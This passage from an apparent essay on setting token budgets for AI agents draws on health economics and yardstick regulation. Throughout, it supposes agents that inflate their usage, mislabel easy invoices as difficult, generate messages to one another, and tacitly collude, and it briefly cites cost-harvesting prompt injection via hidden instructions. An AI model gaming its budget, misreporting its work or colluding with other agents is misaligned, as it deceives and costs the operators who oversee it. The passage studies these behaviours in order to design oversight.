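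The constant also goes out of date quickly. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, even with the same model, feature and review. An operator who changes the harness or the model therefore has to calibrate again. It is safest to calibrate in the unit the budget uses. In one case the paper cites, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information.

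The specification gives a measure of size that is independent of the agent, but the number of tokens per point may not be independent if it comes from the agent's own past tasks. The figure of 400,000 tokens a point came from five earlier features. If the same agent built them and used 30 million tokens instead of 20 million, the rate would be 600,000 and the new feature would get 3.6 million tokens for the same specification. The operator can avoid this by doing trial runs at a chosen budget to learn how many tokens a task takes. These runs should use a separate copy of the agent that gains nothing from a high result.

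### Where calibration fails

Calibration on past jobs can fail when the next job is a different kind of work, even if it would take a person just as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring model training, but in only 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models. If an agent retried until it succeeded, with the same chance each time, it would need an average of 1.3 attempts for the monitoring and four for the code. A rate calibrated on the monitoring would therefore give the agent far too few tokens for the code.

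Research is even harder to size because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. METR has studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR then let six models work on the problem with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Although the job was clearly specified, since anyone can time a training run, the trials gave no rate for converting 16 human hours into a budget for GPT-5 or Opus 4.1.

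A specification can also leave out the hard part. Suppose the operator wants the invoice system to warn the clerk about suspicious invoices. A measurer would count an Entry for the invoice, a Read of past invoices and an Exit for the warning. That is three points, or 1.2 million tokens, half the budget of the ordinary feature above. But nearly all the work is deciding what makes an invoice suspicious. COSMIC treats such processing as part of the data movement and gives it no points of its own. ISO/IEC (2011) therefore excludes software dominated by complex algorithms or specialised rules, such as expert systems and self-learning software. The operator could write out the rules for spotting a suspicious invoice, but would then have done much of the agent's job.

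A complete specification may not stay complete. Jones, in *Read About the Universal Software Metric*, says that software grows by about 2% a month during development, which compounds to 27% over a year. Jones is promoting his own counting method, so the figure deserves some caution, but few people who have commissioned software would dispute that it grows during development. An operator who expects growth should have a person recount after each approved change rather than rely on the agent to report the growth.

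### How far two measurers agree

Two trained people can count different totals from the same requirement. In the example above, one measurer treated the invoice as a single data group. Another might count the invoice's lines as a separate data group because they describe the goods, not the invoice. That adds one Entry and one Write, which makes eight points instead of six. At 400,000 tokens a point, the budget rises from 2.4 million to 3.2 million tokens.

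Connolley (1990), in *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability*, tested the reliability of Albrecht's method, and Kemerer and Porter (1992), in *Improving the reliability of function point measurement*, surveyed practitioners to find the main sources of differences between counts. Simpler rules would make people agree more often, but de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues, in *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis*, argue that existing proposals of this kind simplify too much and threaten accuracy. If every document counted as one data group, both measurers would get six points, but the count would no longer include the work of handling the invoice lines.

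The operator needs consistent counts more than correct ones. If the second measurer had also counted the five earlier features and found a third more points in them, the total would have been about 67 instead of 50. The past work would then have used 300,000 tokens a point, and eight points for the new job would again give an estimate of 2.4 million. The disagreement skews the estimate only when one person sizes the past work and another sizes the new job, or when the same person changes how they count in between.

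Human times vary more than this. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests two skilled people often take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR also averages only the successful attempts, and accounting for failures would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and comes largely from METR's peers.

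If everyone in the sample is just faster than average, calibration corrects for the difference, as it does for the second measurer's habits. It can't do so if stronger people took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler raises as a possibility but could not test. An hour of recorded time would then represent more work on a long task than on a short one, so a rate calibrated on short tasks would underestimate what long tasks need.

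For a single task, differences between measurers probably matter less to the operator than differences between the agent's own attempts. A gap of a third between two counts is smaller than the twofold gap Bai and colleagues found, on average, between an agent's cheapest and most expensive attempts at the same repair. The measurers also gain nothing from a larger budget, so they have no particular reason to overestimate.

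However, their time may cost more than it saves. El-Ramly gives an example in which the model's tokens cost $2 per million read and $10 per million written, and a reviewer earns $30 an hour. If the model reads nine tenths of the tokens for the six-point feature and writes the rest, the tokens cost about $7 in total, as much as 13 minutes of the reviewer's time. Carefully counting one small feature could easily take longer. For the monthly invoices, though, one count of the required steps covers 2,000 invoices, and the operator can reuse it the next month.

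## Budgeting from demand that comes from outside

A supplier invoices the company because it has delivered something and wants to be paid. The supplier sends the invoice whether the agent is efficient or wasteful, and gains nothing if the agent's budget grows. Customers who place orders or report faults also act for their own reasons, and often spend their own money. An operator can therefore count these invoices, orders and fault reports and set the agent's budget from the count.

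This approach also needs the specification, because the list of required checks determines how many tokens an invoice should take. The budget is that figure multiplied by the number of invoices, which is counted outside the agent. If the company buys more, more invoices arrive and the budget rises without any request from the agent.

### Arrivals multiplied by standard work

The calculation is short:

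budget = items that arrive × standard tokens per item + allowance for peaks

With 2,000 invoices at 10,000 tokens each, the first part comes to 20 million tokens. The per-invoice standard has to come from the specification or from trial runs, not from the agent's own bills.

The allowance for peaks depends on when the operator sets the budget. If suppliers send invoices independently, a monthly count that averages 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 45, the square root of the average. An operator who has to fix the budget in advance could allow for two standard deviations, or 90 more invoices, which adds 0.9 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per invoice. This allowance is unnecessary if the operator can release the tokens for each invoice as it arrives.

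Daily peaks matter more if the operator reserves machines or faces a daily limit. Suppose 300 invoices arrive on the last of 20 working days and about 90 on each of the others. The agent needs 3 million tokens on the last day, three times the daily average, to process all 300 that day. If invoices can wait up to two more days, 1.6 million a day is enough. The month's total stays at about 20 million, so the operator needs more capacity on some days but not a larger monthly budget.

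The operator should count the items that arrive, not those the agent finishes. An agent with too few tokens might finish only 1,500 invoices, and a budget based on that number would again give it too few. American hospitals may show the same effect. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, summarises a study of hospital admissions before and after Medicare extended insurance to the elderly in the 1960s. Overall, admissions averaged 12.8 per 100 people before the change and 12.7 after it. They rose by 3.7 per 100 among the elderly but fell slightly among younger and wealthier people. One explanation is that hospitals were already treating about as many people as they could, so the total reflected their capacity more than the demand for care.

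### Messages that look like demand

Suppose the invoice agent can write to a purchasing agent when an invoice doesn't match an order. In one month it sends 700 queries, and the purchasing agent sends 300 questions back. The operator's log holds 3,000 real items: 2,000 invoices, 700 outgoing queries and 300 incoming questions. At 10,000 tokens each, they total 30 million tokens, exactly what the agent requested, but only the 2,000 invoices came from outside the company.

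Some of the queries may be necessary, since the company shouldn't pay for goods it never ordered. But the standard of 10,000 tokens per invoice should already include the average number of tokens used to resolve problems. If it does, an operator who adds tokens for the queries counts them twice.

Messages between agents can also multiply. In this example, each query leads to an average of 0.43 questions in return. If every question then leads to 0.43 further messages, and so on, the original 700 queries produce 1,225 messages in all. If each message led to one reply, the exchange would never end. The purchasing agent's budget would also grow if the operator set it the same way, because the 700 queries would look like outside demand for its services. The two agents could raise each other's budgets without planning to.

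### Induced demand in medicine

Economists have studied this problem mainly in medicine, where the doctor who sells the treatment also advises the patient on how much to buy. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) uses a standard definition, under which doctors induce demand when they influence a patient's demand against what they believe to be the patient's best interests. This definition is narrower than demand that exists only because of something the supplier did, since it excludes follow-up tests that the patient needs.

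In 1959 Milton Roemer and Max Shain observed that hospitals tend to use the beds they build. *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) recounts Roemer's natural experiment, which followed a region where one hospital added many beds. If the number of sick people determined admissions, the extra beds would have stood empty.

*Bed availability and hospital utilization* (Ginsburg, 1983) reports that later estimates of the effect ranged from nothing to a one-to-one relationship. GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, found 29 suitable American studies and combined the 10 for which it could get full statistics. After adjustment for health, age, education and other influences, the correlation between capacity and use was only 0.21. Even so, GAO estimated that one fewer bed per thousand people would have cut admissions in 1983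 by over 4%, worth about $5 billion.

Using evidence from Canada and the United States, Evans (1974) found in *Supplier-Induced Demand* that when the number of doctors rose by 10%, their output rose by around 8%, because they initiated more services. Johnson reports smaller effects in later studies. Fuchs compared American areas in 1978 and estimated that 10% more surgeons per person led to 3% more operations. Cromwell and Mitchell used more data and smaller areas in 1986 and found that the same increase led to 1.3% more elective surgery.

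These differences matter much more when the budget follows demand. If an agent's workload responded to its budget as strongly as Evans's figure implies, a 10% larger budget would bring 8% more items. Those items would raise the budget by another 8%, which would bring 6.4% more items, and so on, until the budget had risen by about 50% in total.

| Estimate | Extra care with 10% more doctors | Eventual budget rise after an initial 10% |
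| --- | --- | --- |
| Evans | About 8% | About 50% |
| Fuchs | 3% | About 14% |
| Cromwell and Mitchell | 1.3% | About 11.5% |

The method behind the last two estimates has a serious weakness, because doctors may settle where demand is already high and the statistical corrections may not remove this effect. Dranove and Wehner showed the problem in 1994 by applying a similar method to obstetricians. More obstetricians appeared to cause more births, even though obstetricians are unlikely to influence how many births occur.

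*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1996) had a better design. American fertility fell between 1970 and 1982 for reasons that had nothing to do with obstetricians, so obstetricians lost income. If they induced demand to make up for it, they should have performed more caesareans, which paid better than vaginal deliveries. They did, but the effect was modest. A 10% fall in fertility went with a 0.6 percentage point rise in the probability of a caesarean, and Johnson estimates that obstetricians replaced about 10% of their lost income this way.

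Later work has not settled how large the effect is in general. *Association between physician density and health care consumption*, a systematic review by Léonard, Stordeur and Roberfroid (2009), consistently found an association, but its size varied with the specialty, the area and the adjustments. The review concluded that the importance of induced demand remained poorly understood. *Physician agency in China* notes that doctors in France provided more services per consultation as their numbers rose, while Norwegian studies found no induced demand despite similar rules and fees. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated a 1999 analysis of how doctors respond to caesarean fees and found that other trends over the same period explained much of the original effect.

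The medical evidence gives an operator good reason to look for induced demand, but it doesn't show how much to expect from an agent. An agent might induce more than a doctor, because inducing demand takes a doctor's time and risks their reputation, while an agent can send another message with almost no time or risk. It might also induce less, since an agent that gains nothing from a larger budget has no reason to create work.

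The caesareans also show that a supplier can do more for each customer without attracting more customers, since births were falling while the treatment per birth became more expensive. The arrivals calculation guards against this by fixing the standard work per item, much as capitation pays a doctor a set sum per patient. Johnson cites several studies in which doctors paid by capitation spent less time with patients and provided less care. An invoice agent with a fixed 10,000 tokens per invoice could likewise skip checks, so the operator still has to inspect the work.

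### Work that agents create for other agents

Software companies already have agents whose output creates work for other agents. A programmer, or an agent that a programmer directs, submits each change as a pull request, which someone usually reviews before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer.

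The company reached the goal ten months later. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the AI shares cover the same periods as the totals, the number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose about 14-fold.

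A reviewing agent can't make developers submit more changes, so the number of pull requests qualifies as an outside measure of that agent's need. But the company pays for both the agents that write code and the agents that review it. An operator with several agents therefore has to count demand where it enters the whole group. Otherwise each agent's budget can look sound while the group mostly generates work for itself.

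He and colleagues found little sign that developers were merely inflating the count. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers caution that these figures don't measure the value of the added code. The cost per pull request also rose. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of the AI tools rose about 20-fold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A budget based on the number of pull requests and the July cost would have covered less than a tenth of the April spending. Some of that gap is probably due to developers who had barely started using the tool in July, but it still shows how quickly a standard cost per item can go out of date.

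It is less clear whether AI-written code also needs more review per item. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on pull requests labeled as AI-authored, but no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Either way, the effect per item is small next to the threefold rise in volume. Automating the reviews may not make the workload easier for developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no link between adopting AI review and finding it easier to keep up.

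The same company is also an example of how automated messages can inflate an apparent workload. Review bots wrote about half of all the comments that He and colleagues recorded. If an agent's job were to answer comments, and its budget depended on their number, about half of its measured demand would come from other software. Some of those comments may have found real faults, but the number of comments would still be a better measure of how much the bots wrote than of how much work people wanted.

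### Tracing requests to their origin

One defence is to trace every request to the human decision or payment that began it. When an invoice arrives, software that the agent cannot alter gives it an identifier. Every later message about that invoice must carry the identifier, and the operator counts distinct identifiers instead of messages. In the example, the 700 queries and 300 questions all concern invoices already among the 2,000, so the count stays at 2,000 and the budget at 20 million.

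The operator needs a rule for what to count as demand, because tracing a message shows where it came from but not whether anyone needed it. If the operator gives tokens for every message with a valid identifier, the agent can get tokens for a pointless query by attaching a real invoice number to it.

The operator also has to record the origin at the start, because it is hard to reconstruct later. He and colleagues identified automated accounts from their usernames and behavior, and had to judge borderline cases by hand. The company had its own label for AI-authored pull requests, but the label could miss or misattribute the use of AI, so the researchers used the tools' usage logs to establish when developers adopted AI.

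Even a perfect trace can lead back to a human decision that does little to justify the work. A manager's single instruction to check an inbox every hour authorises 720 checks in a 30-day month. The human developers in He and colleagues' study had a target to meet, so tracing a pull request to one of them would not show that a customer wanted the change. A payment is usually better evidence of demand, because the payer gives something up.

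### Counting only authenticated outsiders

The operator could also count only items from outsiders whose identity the operator has checked, such as suppliers on an approved list or customers who have signed in and paid. This rule stops an agent from inventing customers and excludes messages from the company's other agents. For the invoice agent, it would exclude all 1,000 internal messages, even if nobody had traced them.

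Checking identities does much less against induced demand. The patients in the medical studies were real people whom the hospital could identify, but knowing who they were would not have revealed whether they needed the treatment. Payment is also a weaker safeguard when someone else pays. Many of these patients had insurers who paid for them, and Roemer and Shain assumed that patients had insurance, so the price would not keep them away from the extra beds.

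An authenticated outsider can also be hostile. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who drive up a victim's costs with either many simple queries or a few very demanding ones. A companion entry, *Agentic Resource Consumption*, covers instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as one to summarise a text 1,000 times. An invoice from an approved supplier could contain such an instruction and raise the agent's costs even though the count of invoices was correct.

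A fixed token standard per invoice limits the damage from an invoice that takes many tokens to process, but only if the operator enforces it on each invoice. If the operator enforces only the monthly total, one malicious invoice could use up the tokens for hundreds of others. A flood of simple ones is harder to handle because it raises the number of invoices. The operator then has to check whether each invoice matches a delivery, which also uses tokens.

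### Changing the agent's capacity

Demand that comes from outside shouldn't depend on the agent's budget. The operator can test this by giving the agent 20 million tokens in some months and 30 million in others, choosing the months at random. Suppose 2,000 invoices arrive every month under either budget, but the agent exchanges 500 messages with the purchasing agent in months with the smaller budget and 1,000 in months with the larger one. The extra budget then caused half of those 1,000 messages.

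Random choice avoids the flaw that Dranove and Wehner exposed. An operator who only looks at past records will find that agents with bigger budgets had more work, because operators give bigger budgets to agents they expect to be busy. The operator can also check something the agent cannot influence, such as invoices from suppliers it cannot contact. If those also rise in the months with a large budget, something other than the agent is probably responsible. Delamater and colleagues similarly used admissions for heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures as a guide to real need, because doctors have little doubt that such patients belong in hospital.

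Small effects take time to detect. If invoices arrive independently, the difference between two monthly counts has a standard deviation of about 63. An agent that induced 5% more invoices would add 100 a month, and a difference that size between two months could easily be chance. With four months at each budget, the standard error of the difference in monthly averages falls to about 32, so a difference of 100 would be unlikely to be chance. Seasonal swings would make the test take longer.

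The result can mislead in both directions. More capacity can shorten waiting times, which may lead people to ask for more help. Johnson raises this objection to the early medical studies. A support agent that answers in one minute instead of two hours may get more questions from customers who really want answers. This demand depends on the agent's capacity, but it may still be worth meeting.

The test can also miss inducement entirely. In the standard model that Johnson describes, doctors who lose income induce more demand only if the loss makes extra income more valuable to them. Otherwise, they induce the same amount at every income. Likewise, the test would miss an agent that sends 1,000 unnecessary messages a month whatever its budget. Tracing would catch those messages, so the two methods work better together.

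### Agents that create demand as part of their job

None of these defences works well for an agent whose job is to influence outsiders. A marketing agent is supposed to bring in orders that would not otherwise exist. The number of orders may be a sound basis for the budget of the agent that processes them, but not for the marketing agent's budget, because more marketing brings more orders, which would justify still more marketing. The operator needs to know whether the profit from additional orders exceeds the cost of winning them, which can't be determined from the number of orders alone.

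Negotiation has a similar problem. Every counteroffer comes from an authenticated outsider, but it is a response to the agent's own offer. If the operator budgets by the number of messages from the other side, an agent can get more tokens by prolonging the talks. Budgeting by the number of contracts the company wants negotiated removes this incentive, although some contracts will legitimately take more rounds than others.

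An agent that advises customers most resembles the doctor. If it both recommends additional services and carries them out, its customers will sincerely request those services and may pay for them, so the requests will pass both tracing and authentication. The operator could borrow a method from a Chinese study by Currie and colleagues, reviewed by Johnson, that sent fake patients to doctors who had a financial incentive to prescribe. Some of the patients signaled that they knew when medication was appropriate, and doctors prescribed 25% more often to those who did not. An operator can send scripted customers to an agent far more cheaply. A difference in its advice between the two groups would be a warning sign but not proof, because the agent, like the doctors, might infer a customer's preferences from the customer's knowledge.

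Some internal work has no customer. For a monthly check of the company's accounts, the operator can still count the transactions, which mostly come from suppliers and customers. But nobody outside the company orders a search for security weaknesses or a rewrite of old software, and the number of weaknesses or rewrites depends partly on how hard the agent looks. The operator has to estimate the size of such jobs from a specification, or look at what other agents use for the same work.

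## Comparing agents that do the same work

Suppose the company has five agents that each process 2,000 invoices a month. Four of them use 9,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 11,000 tokens per invoice. The fifth asks for 15,000, or 30 million tokens for the month. The operator can ignore the request and give the fifth agent the average of the other four, which is 10,000 tokens per invoice or 20 million for the month. This budget is a yardstick, meaning one computed from what other agents use on comparable work.

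The fifth agent gets 20 million tokens whether it asks for 15,000 per invoice or 50,000, and it can't raise next month's budget by using more tokens this month. The operator also doesn't need to know how many tokens a data movement or a human hour should take.

### Yardstick competition

Economists developed this idea for regulating monopolies. A monopoly that is allowed to charge whatever covers its costs has little reason to reduce them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed setting each firm's price from the costs of identical firms. A firm that cuts its costs then keeps the savings, because its price stays the same. Regulators have since used versions of this for Japanese railways, Norwegian buses and British water companies. Some of these schemes have improved efficiency or lowered prices, while others have done less well.

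For agents, the rule is:

budget = the agent's number of invoices × the other agents' average tokens per invoice

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under yardstick competition*, use a slightly adapted version of Shleifer's model that shows why the rule can lead to efficient costs. A firm with a cost of c per unit charges a price p and sells q(p) units. It also gets a benefit B(c) from slack, because keeping costs down takes effort. Its payoff is

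payoff = (p − c) × q(p) + B(c)

If the regulator sets the price equal to the firm's own cost, the firm never profits from its sales, so it lets its costs rise until more slack brings no further benefit. If the regulator uses another firm's cost instead, the firm can't affect its price. Cutting its unit cost by a dollar then earns it a dollar on each of the q(p) units it sells, but the firm gives up B′(c) in benefits from slack. It keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss. Identical firms end up with the same cost, so each firm's price equals its own cost, and no other cost level would make customers and firms better off in total.

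This result holds only under conditions that an operator can't assume. The firms must face the same costs, or differ only in ways the regulator can observe. A firm must also gain from what it saves. An agent that gets nothing for unused tokens has no reason to use fewer than 20 million, although it still can't get more by asking. The operator must also let an agent that exceeds its budget run out of tokens, or charge it for the excess. If the agent expects to get more tokens anyway, it can ignore the yardstick.

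The operator must also exclude an agent's own token use from the average that sets its allowance. Suppose four agents average 10,000 tokens per invoice and a fifth uses 15,000. Averaging all five would raise the fifth agent's allowance from 10,000 to 11,000 tokens per invoice, and every extra 1,000 tokens it used would add another 200.

Like any fixed allowance per invoice, a yardstick also rewards an agent for saving tokens by doing worse work. Medicare pays American hospitals a flat rate per admission, based on the national average cost for the diagnosis. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, describes the fear that hospitals would discharge patients too early. The average Medicare stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, but a 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence that care had become worse. Hospitals can attract more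 patients, and so more payments, by providing good care, but an invoice agent gets its 2,000 invoices however well it works. Its operator therefore has more reason to inspect the results.

### Correcting for differences in the work

Agents that do similar work rarely get identical tasks. If a quarter of the fifth agent's invoices are poor scans and the others receive hardly any, a budget based on the plain average will be too small for it.

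One remedy is regression, which estimates how token use changes with the features of the work, using many agents' records. Suppose it estimates 9,500 tokens for a clean invoice and 6,000 more for a scanned one. If a quarter of an agent's invoices are scanned, it should average 11,000 tokens per invoice, or 22 million a month for 2,000 invoices. The operator should leave the fifth agent's own records out of the regression, for the same reason as before.

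A regression predicts what an average agent would use, including the average amount of waste. Data envelopment analysis instead compares each agent with the best practice that the operator has observed. The method looks for the combination of other agents' work that covers at least what this agent did with the fewest tokens. Here is an example with two other agents:

| Agent | Clean invoices | Scanned invoices | Tokens used |
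| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 18 million |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 million |
| The agent under review | 1,500 | 500 | 30 million |

Half of A's monthly work plus half of B's is 1,500 clean invoices and 500 scanned ones, which would use 21 million tokens. The agent under review used 30 million tokens for the same work, so its efficiency score is 21/30, or 70%, and its budget would be 21 million. With more agents and more kinds of work, a computer uses linear programming to find the combination that does the same work with the fewest tokens.

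Utility regulators use the method in much the same way. Norway's energy regulator uses it to help set the revenue of electricity networks, with cost as the input and outputs such as customers and power lines. Germany's regulator calculates scores with both data envelopment analysis and a statistical method, and gives each network company its most favourable score. This seems sensible when a low score may reflect a fault in the comparison rather than waste.

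Such faults are likely if the records leave out part of the work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. The available measures, such as code changes, role and team, explained only 38% of the variation in token spending between engineers. Among weeks with similar numbers of code changes, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Much of the unexplained spending may have been useful, because engineers also used agents for research, analysis and planning. A regression should work better for invoices, which vary much less than engineers' jobs, but the operator still shouldn't assume that all the spending it fails to explain is waste.

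Data envelopment analysis can also overrate agents that do unusual work. If only one agent handles invoices in Japanese, no combination of the others covers that work, so the agent scores 100% however much it spends. As the operator adds categories, more agents will look efficient for this reason.

The agents also have to run on the same software, or harness. *TokenCast* compares models under two harnesses on the coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. Under one, Qwen3.8-27B used a median of 526,000 tokens, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Under the other, it used a median of 211,500, less than half as many as Claude. If an operator ran each model under a different harness, a difference in token use could come from the harnesses rather than the models.

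### When the agent labels its own work

Both corrections require someone to record which invoices are difficult. If the agent keeps this record, it can get a larger budget by labeling easy invoices as difficult, without asking for more or using more tokens.

American hospitals had the same opportunity. Medicare pays them a flat rate that depends on which of about 500 diagnosis groups their staff assign the patient to. Medicare's administrators recalculate each group's weight every year from hospitals' average charges. A hospital therefore gains little by spending more on a patient, but it can gain by recording a costlier diagnosis, a practice known as upcoding.

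Hospitals' response to these prices is hard to measure because the prices follow costs. Dafny (2003), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, got around this by studying a 1988 rule change. Before the change, in each of 95 pairs of groups with the same main diagnosis, the better-paid group covered patients who had complications or were over 69. An independent federal commission found that, among patients without complications, charges were only 4% higher for those over 69, while complications raised charges by 30%. Medicare's administrators had reached a similar conclusion in their own analysis and dropped the age rule, so only a complication qualified a patient for the better-paid group. That group's weight rose by an average of 11.3%, while the other group's fell by 6.2%. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, recording a complication now raised the payment by 44%.

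Hospitals reported complications more often for diagnoses where the price gap widened more. Dafny estimates that the average widening raised the share of patients in the better-paid group by 1.5 percentage points among younger patients and 2.2 points among older ones. Upcoding in response to the change brought hospitals about $330–425 million a year. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, estimate that upcoding could add five or more percentage points to a hospital's operating margin.

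Hospitals mostly changed their records rather than their work. The published version of the study, Dafny (2005), again found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of the patients they were paid more to treat or gave those patients more care. An operator who checked only for unnecessary work would have missed most of the hospitals' response.

An invoice agent could do the same. If the operator allows 9,000 tokens for a clean invoice and 15,000 for a difficult one, an agent with 1,500 clean and 500 difficult invoices should get 21 million tokens. If it instead labels all 2,000 as difficult, it gets 30 million.

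Recalculating the allowances from the agents' actual use doesn't solve this. Suppose most agents mislabel 500 of their clean invoices as difficult but still use the right number of tokens on each. Their "difficult" invoices then include 500 that use 15,000 tokens and 500 that use 9,000, so the allowance for a difficult invoice falls to 12,000. The agents that mislabel still get the 21 million tokens they need. An agent that labels its invoices correctly gets only 19.5 million, which is too few, so it has a reason to start mislabeling too. Something similar may have happened among hospitals. Dafny cites research by Silverman and Skinner in which nonprofit hospitals upcoded more where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market.

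Cutting everyone's budget is no better. In 1990 Medicare's administrators reduced all weights by 1.22%, mainly to correct errors in their own calculations. According to Dafny, the cut more than offset the gains from upcoding, but it also applied to hospitals that hadn't upcoded.

Labels are safer when they come from something the agent doesn't control, such as the file format or the number of pages. Where a label needs judgement, the operator can have someone else relabel a random sample. Researchers did this for Medicare by sending patient records from 1986 and 1987 to an independent group of expert coders, and concluded that upcoding explained about a third of the rise in the average weight, although the estimate was imprecise. The operator can also use fewer categories with smaller gaps between them. This should reduce mislabeling, because hospitals upcoded more where the gap was larger,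 but it also makes the budgets less accurate for agents whose work really is harder.

### Agents that share a model

A yardstick works best when the compared agents face the same conditions but make mistakes independently. Tangerås describes each firm's productivity as partly common to the whole industry and partly specific to the firm. If all the suppliers switch to a longer invoice form, every agent uses more tokens and the yardstick rises, as it should. Waste by a single agent can be detected by comparing its token use with the others'.

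AI agents may be copies of one model, so they can also share bad habits. If all five reread the supplier record at every step, each uses more tokens than a competent method would need, but none looks wasteful compared with the others. The token counts would be the same if the invoices had become harder. If the other four agents inflate their use by half, the average rises from 10,000 to 15,000 tokens per invoice, and the fifth agent gets its 30 million tokens.

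Using different models may help less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

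*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. This matters because averaging removes only the part of the error that agents don't share. If n agents have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one agent's error, is

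√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If four agents' errors are independent, the error of their average is half as large as a single agent's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average's error is still 91% as large as one agent's, and adding more agents would not bring it below 88%.

These experiments measured wrong answers, and wasted tokens may not follow the same pattern. Bai and colleagues found that token use differs between models, so the fairest comparison for an agent is with others running the same model. But those agents are also the most likely to share its waste. An operator who compares agents running different models will detect more waste but will also mistake some real differences in need for waste.

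### Inflating together

Agents that want bigger budgets could also inflate their use deliberately. Under a yardstick, an agent's extra spending raises only the other agents' budgets, so it gains only if they inflate theirs too. Firms can arrange this by contract or come to do it over time without any agreement.

Potters and colleagues tested the second possibility with students in Tilburg. Each student acted as a monopoly and was paired with another student for 50 rounds. In one version, each student's maximum price was the other's cost, as Shleifer proposed. The efficient cost was 4, and the most profitable cost for the pair was 20. The average cost started at about 13 and rose to 18.4 by round 40. In more than half of the pairs, both students chose exactly 20 in most rounds.

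In the other version, both students' maximum price was the average of their two costs. In theory, this is less efficient because a student's own cost affects their price. But fewer than a fifth of the pairs colluded fully in most rounds, and the total benefit to customers and firms averaged 88% of the maximum, compared with 76% under Shleifer's rule. Potters and colleagues suggest that a high cost signals cooperation more clearly under Shleifer's rule, because there it helps only the other player. With more firms, the two rules become nearly the same and coordination probably becomes harder under both, so this result doesn't mean that an operator should include an agent's own use in its yardstick.

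Language models can cooperate in a similar way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent gets a share equal to its fraction of the total bids and pays what it bids. In the two-agent game, if both agents bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9. The agents ran in separate sessions and could not talk, yet they lowered their bids over repeated rounds and ended close to the best joint result.

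However, the agents' instructions had said that lower bids would benefit everyone and had suggested how to signal cooperation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit competed instead. The result shows that these agents could carry out a cooperative strategy without communicating, but not that they would invent one. In a related game about production levels, an agent punished an opponent that stopped cooperating, then cooperated again once the opponent backed down.

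Larger groups of agents failed to cooperate when they could see only the total of everyone's actions. This suggests that an operator should not publish each agent's token use. An agent with four comparators can then learn only their average use from its budget, so it would find it difficult to tell which of them are cooperating. Cooperation in the production game also weakened toward the last round, as it did among the students, but a monthly budget usually has no known last round.

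*Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) concludes that collusion harms society only if firms can commit to side payments. Agents could make such payments by transferring unused tokens or doing each other's tasks, so the operator should also block or record both. Blocking transfers is worthwhile but not enough, because the model assumes that firms agree in advance and can't communicate later, whereas the Tilburg students colluded through repeated play without any side payments. An earlier version of the paper found that collusion remains costly even when the firms' private information is almost perfectly correlated, which is close to the case of several copies processing similar invoices.

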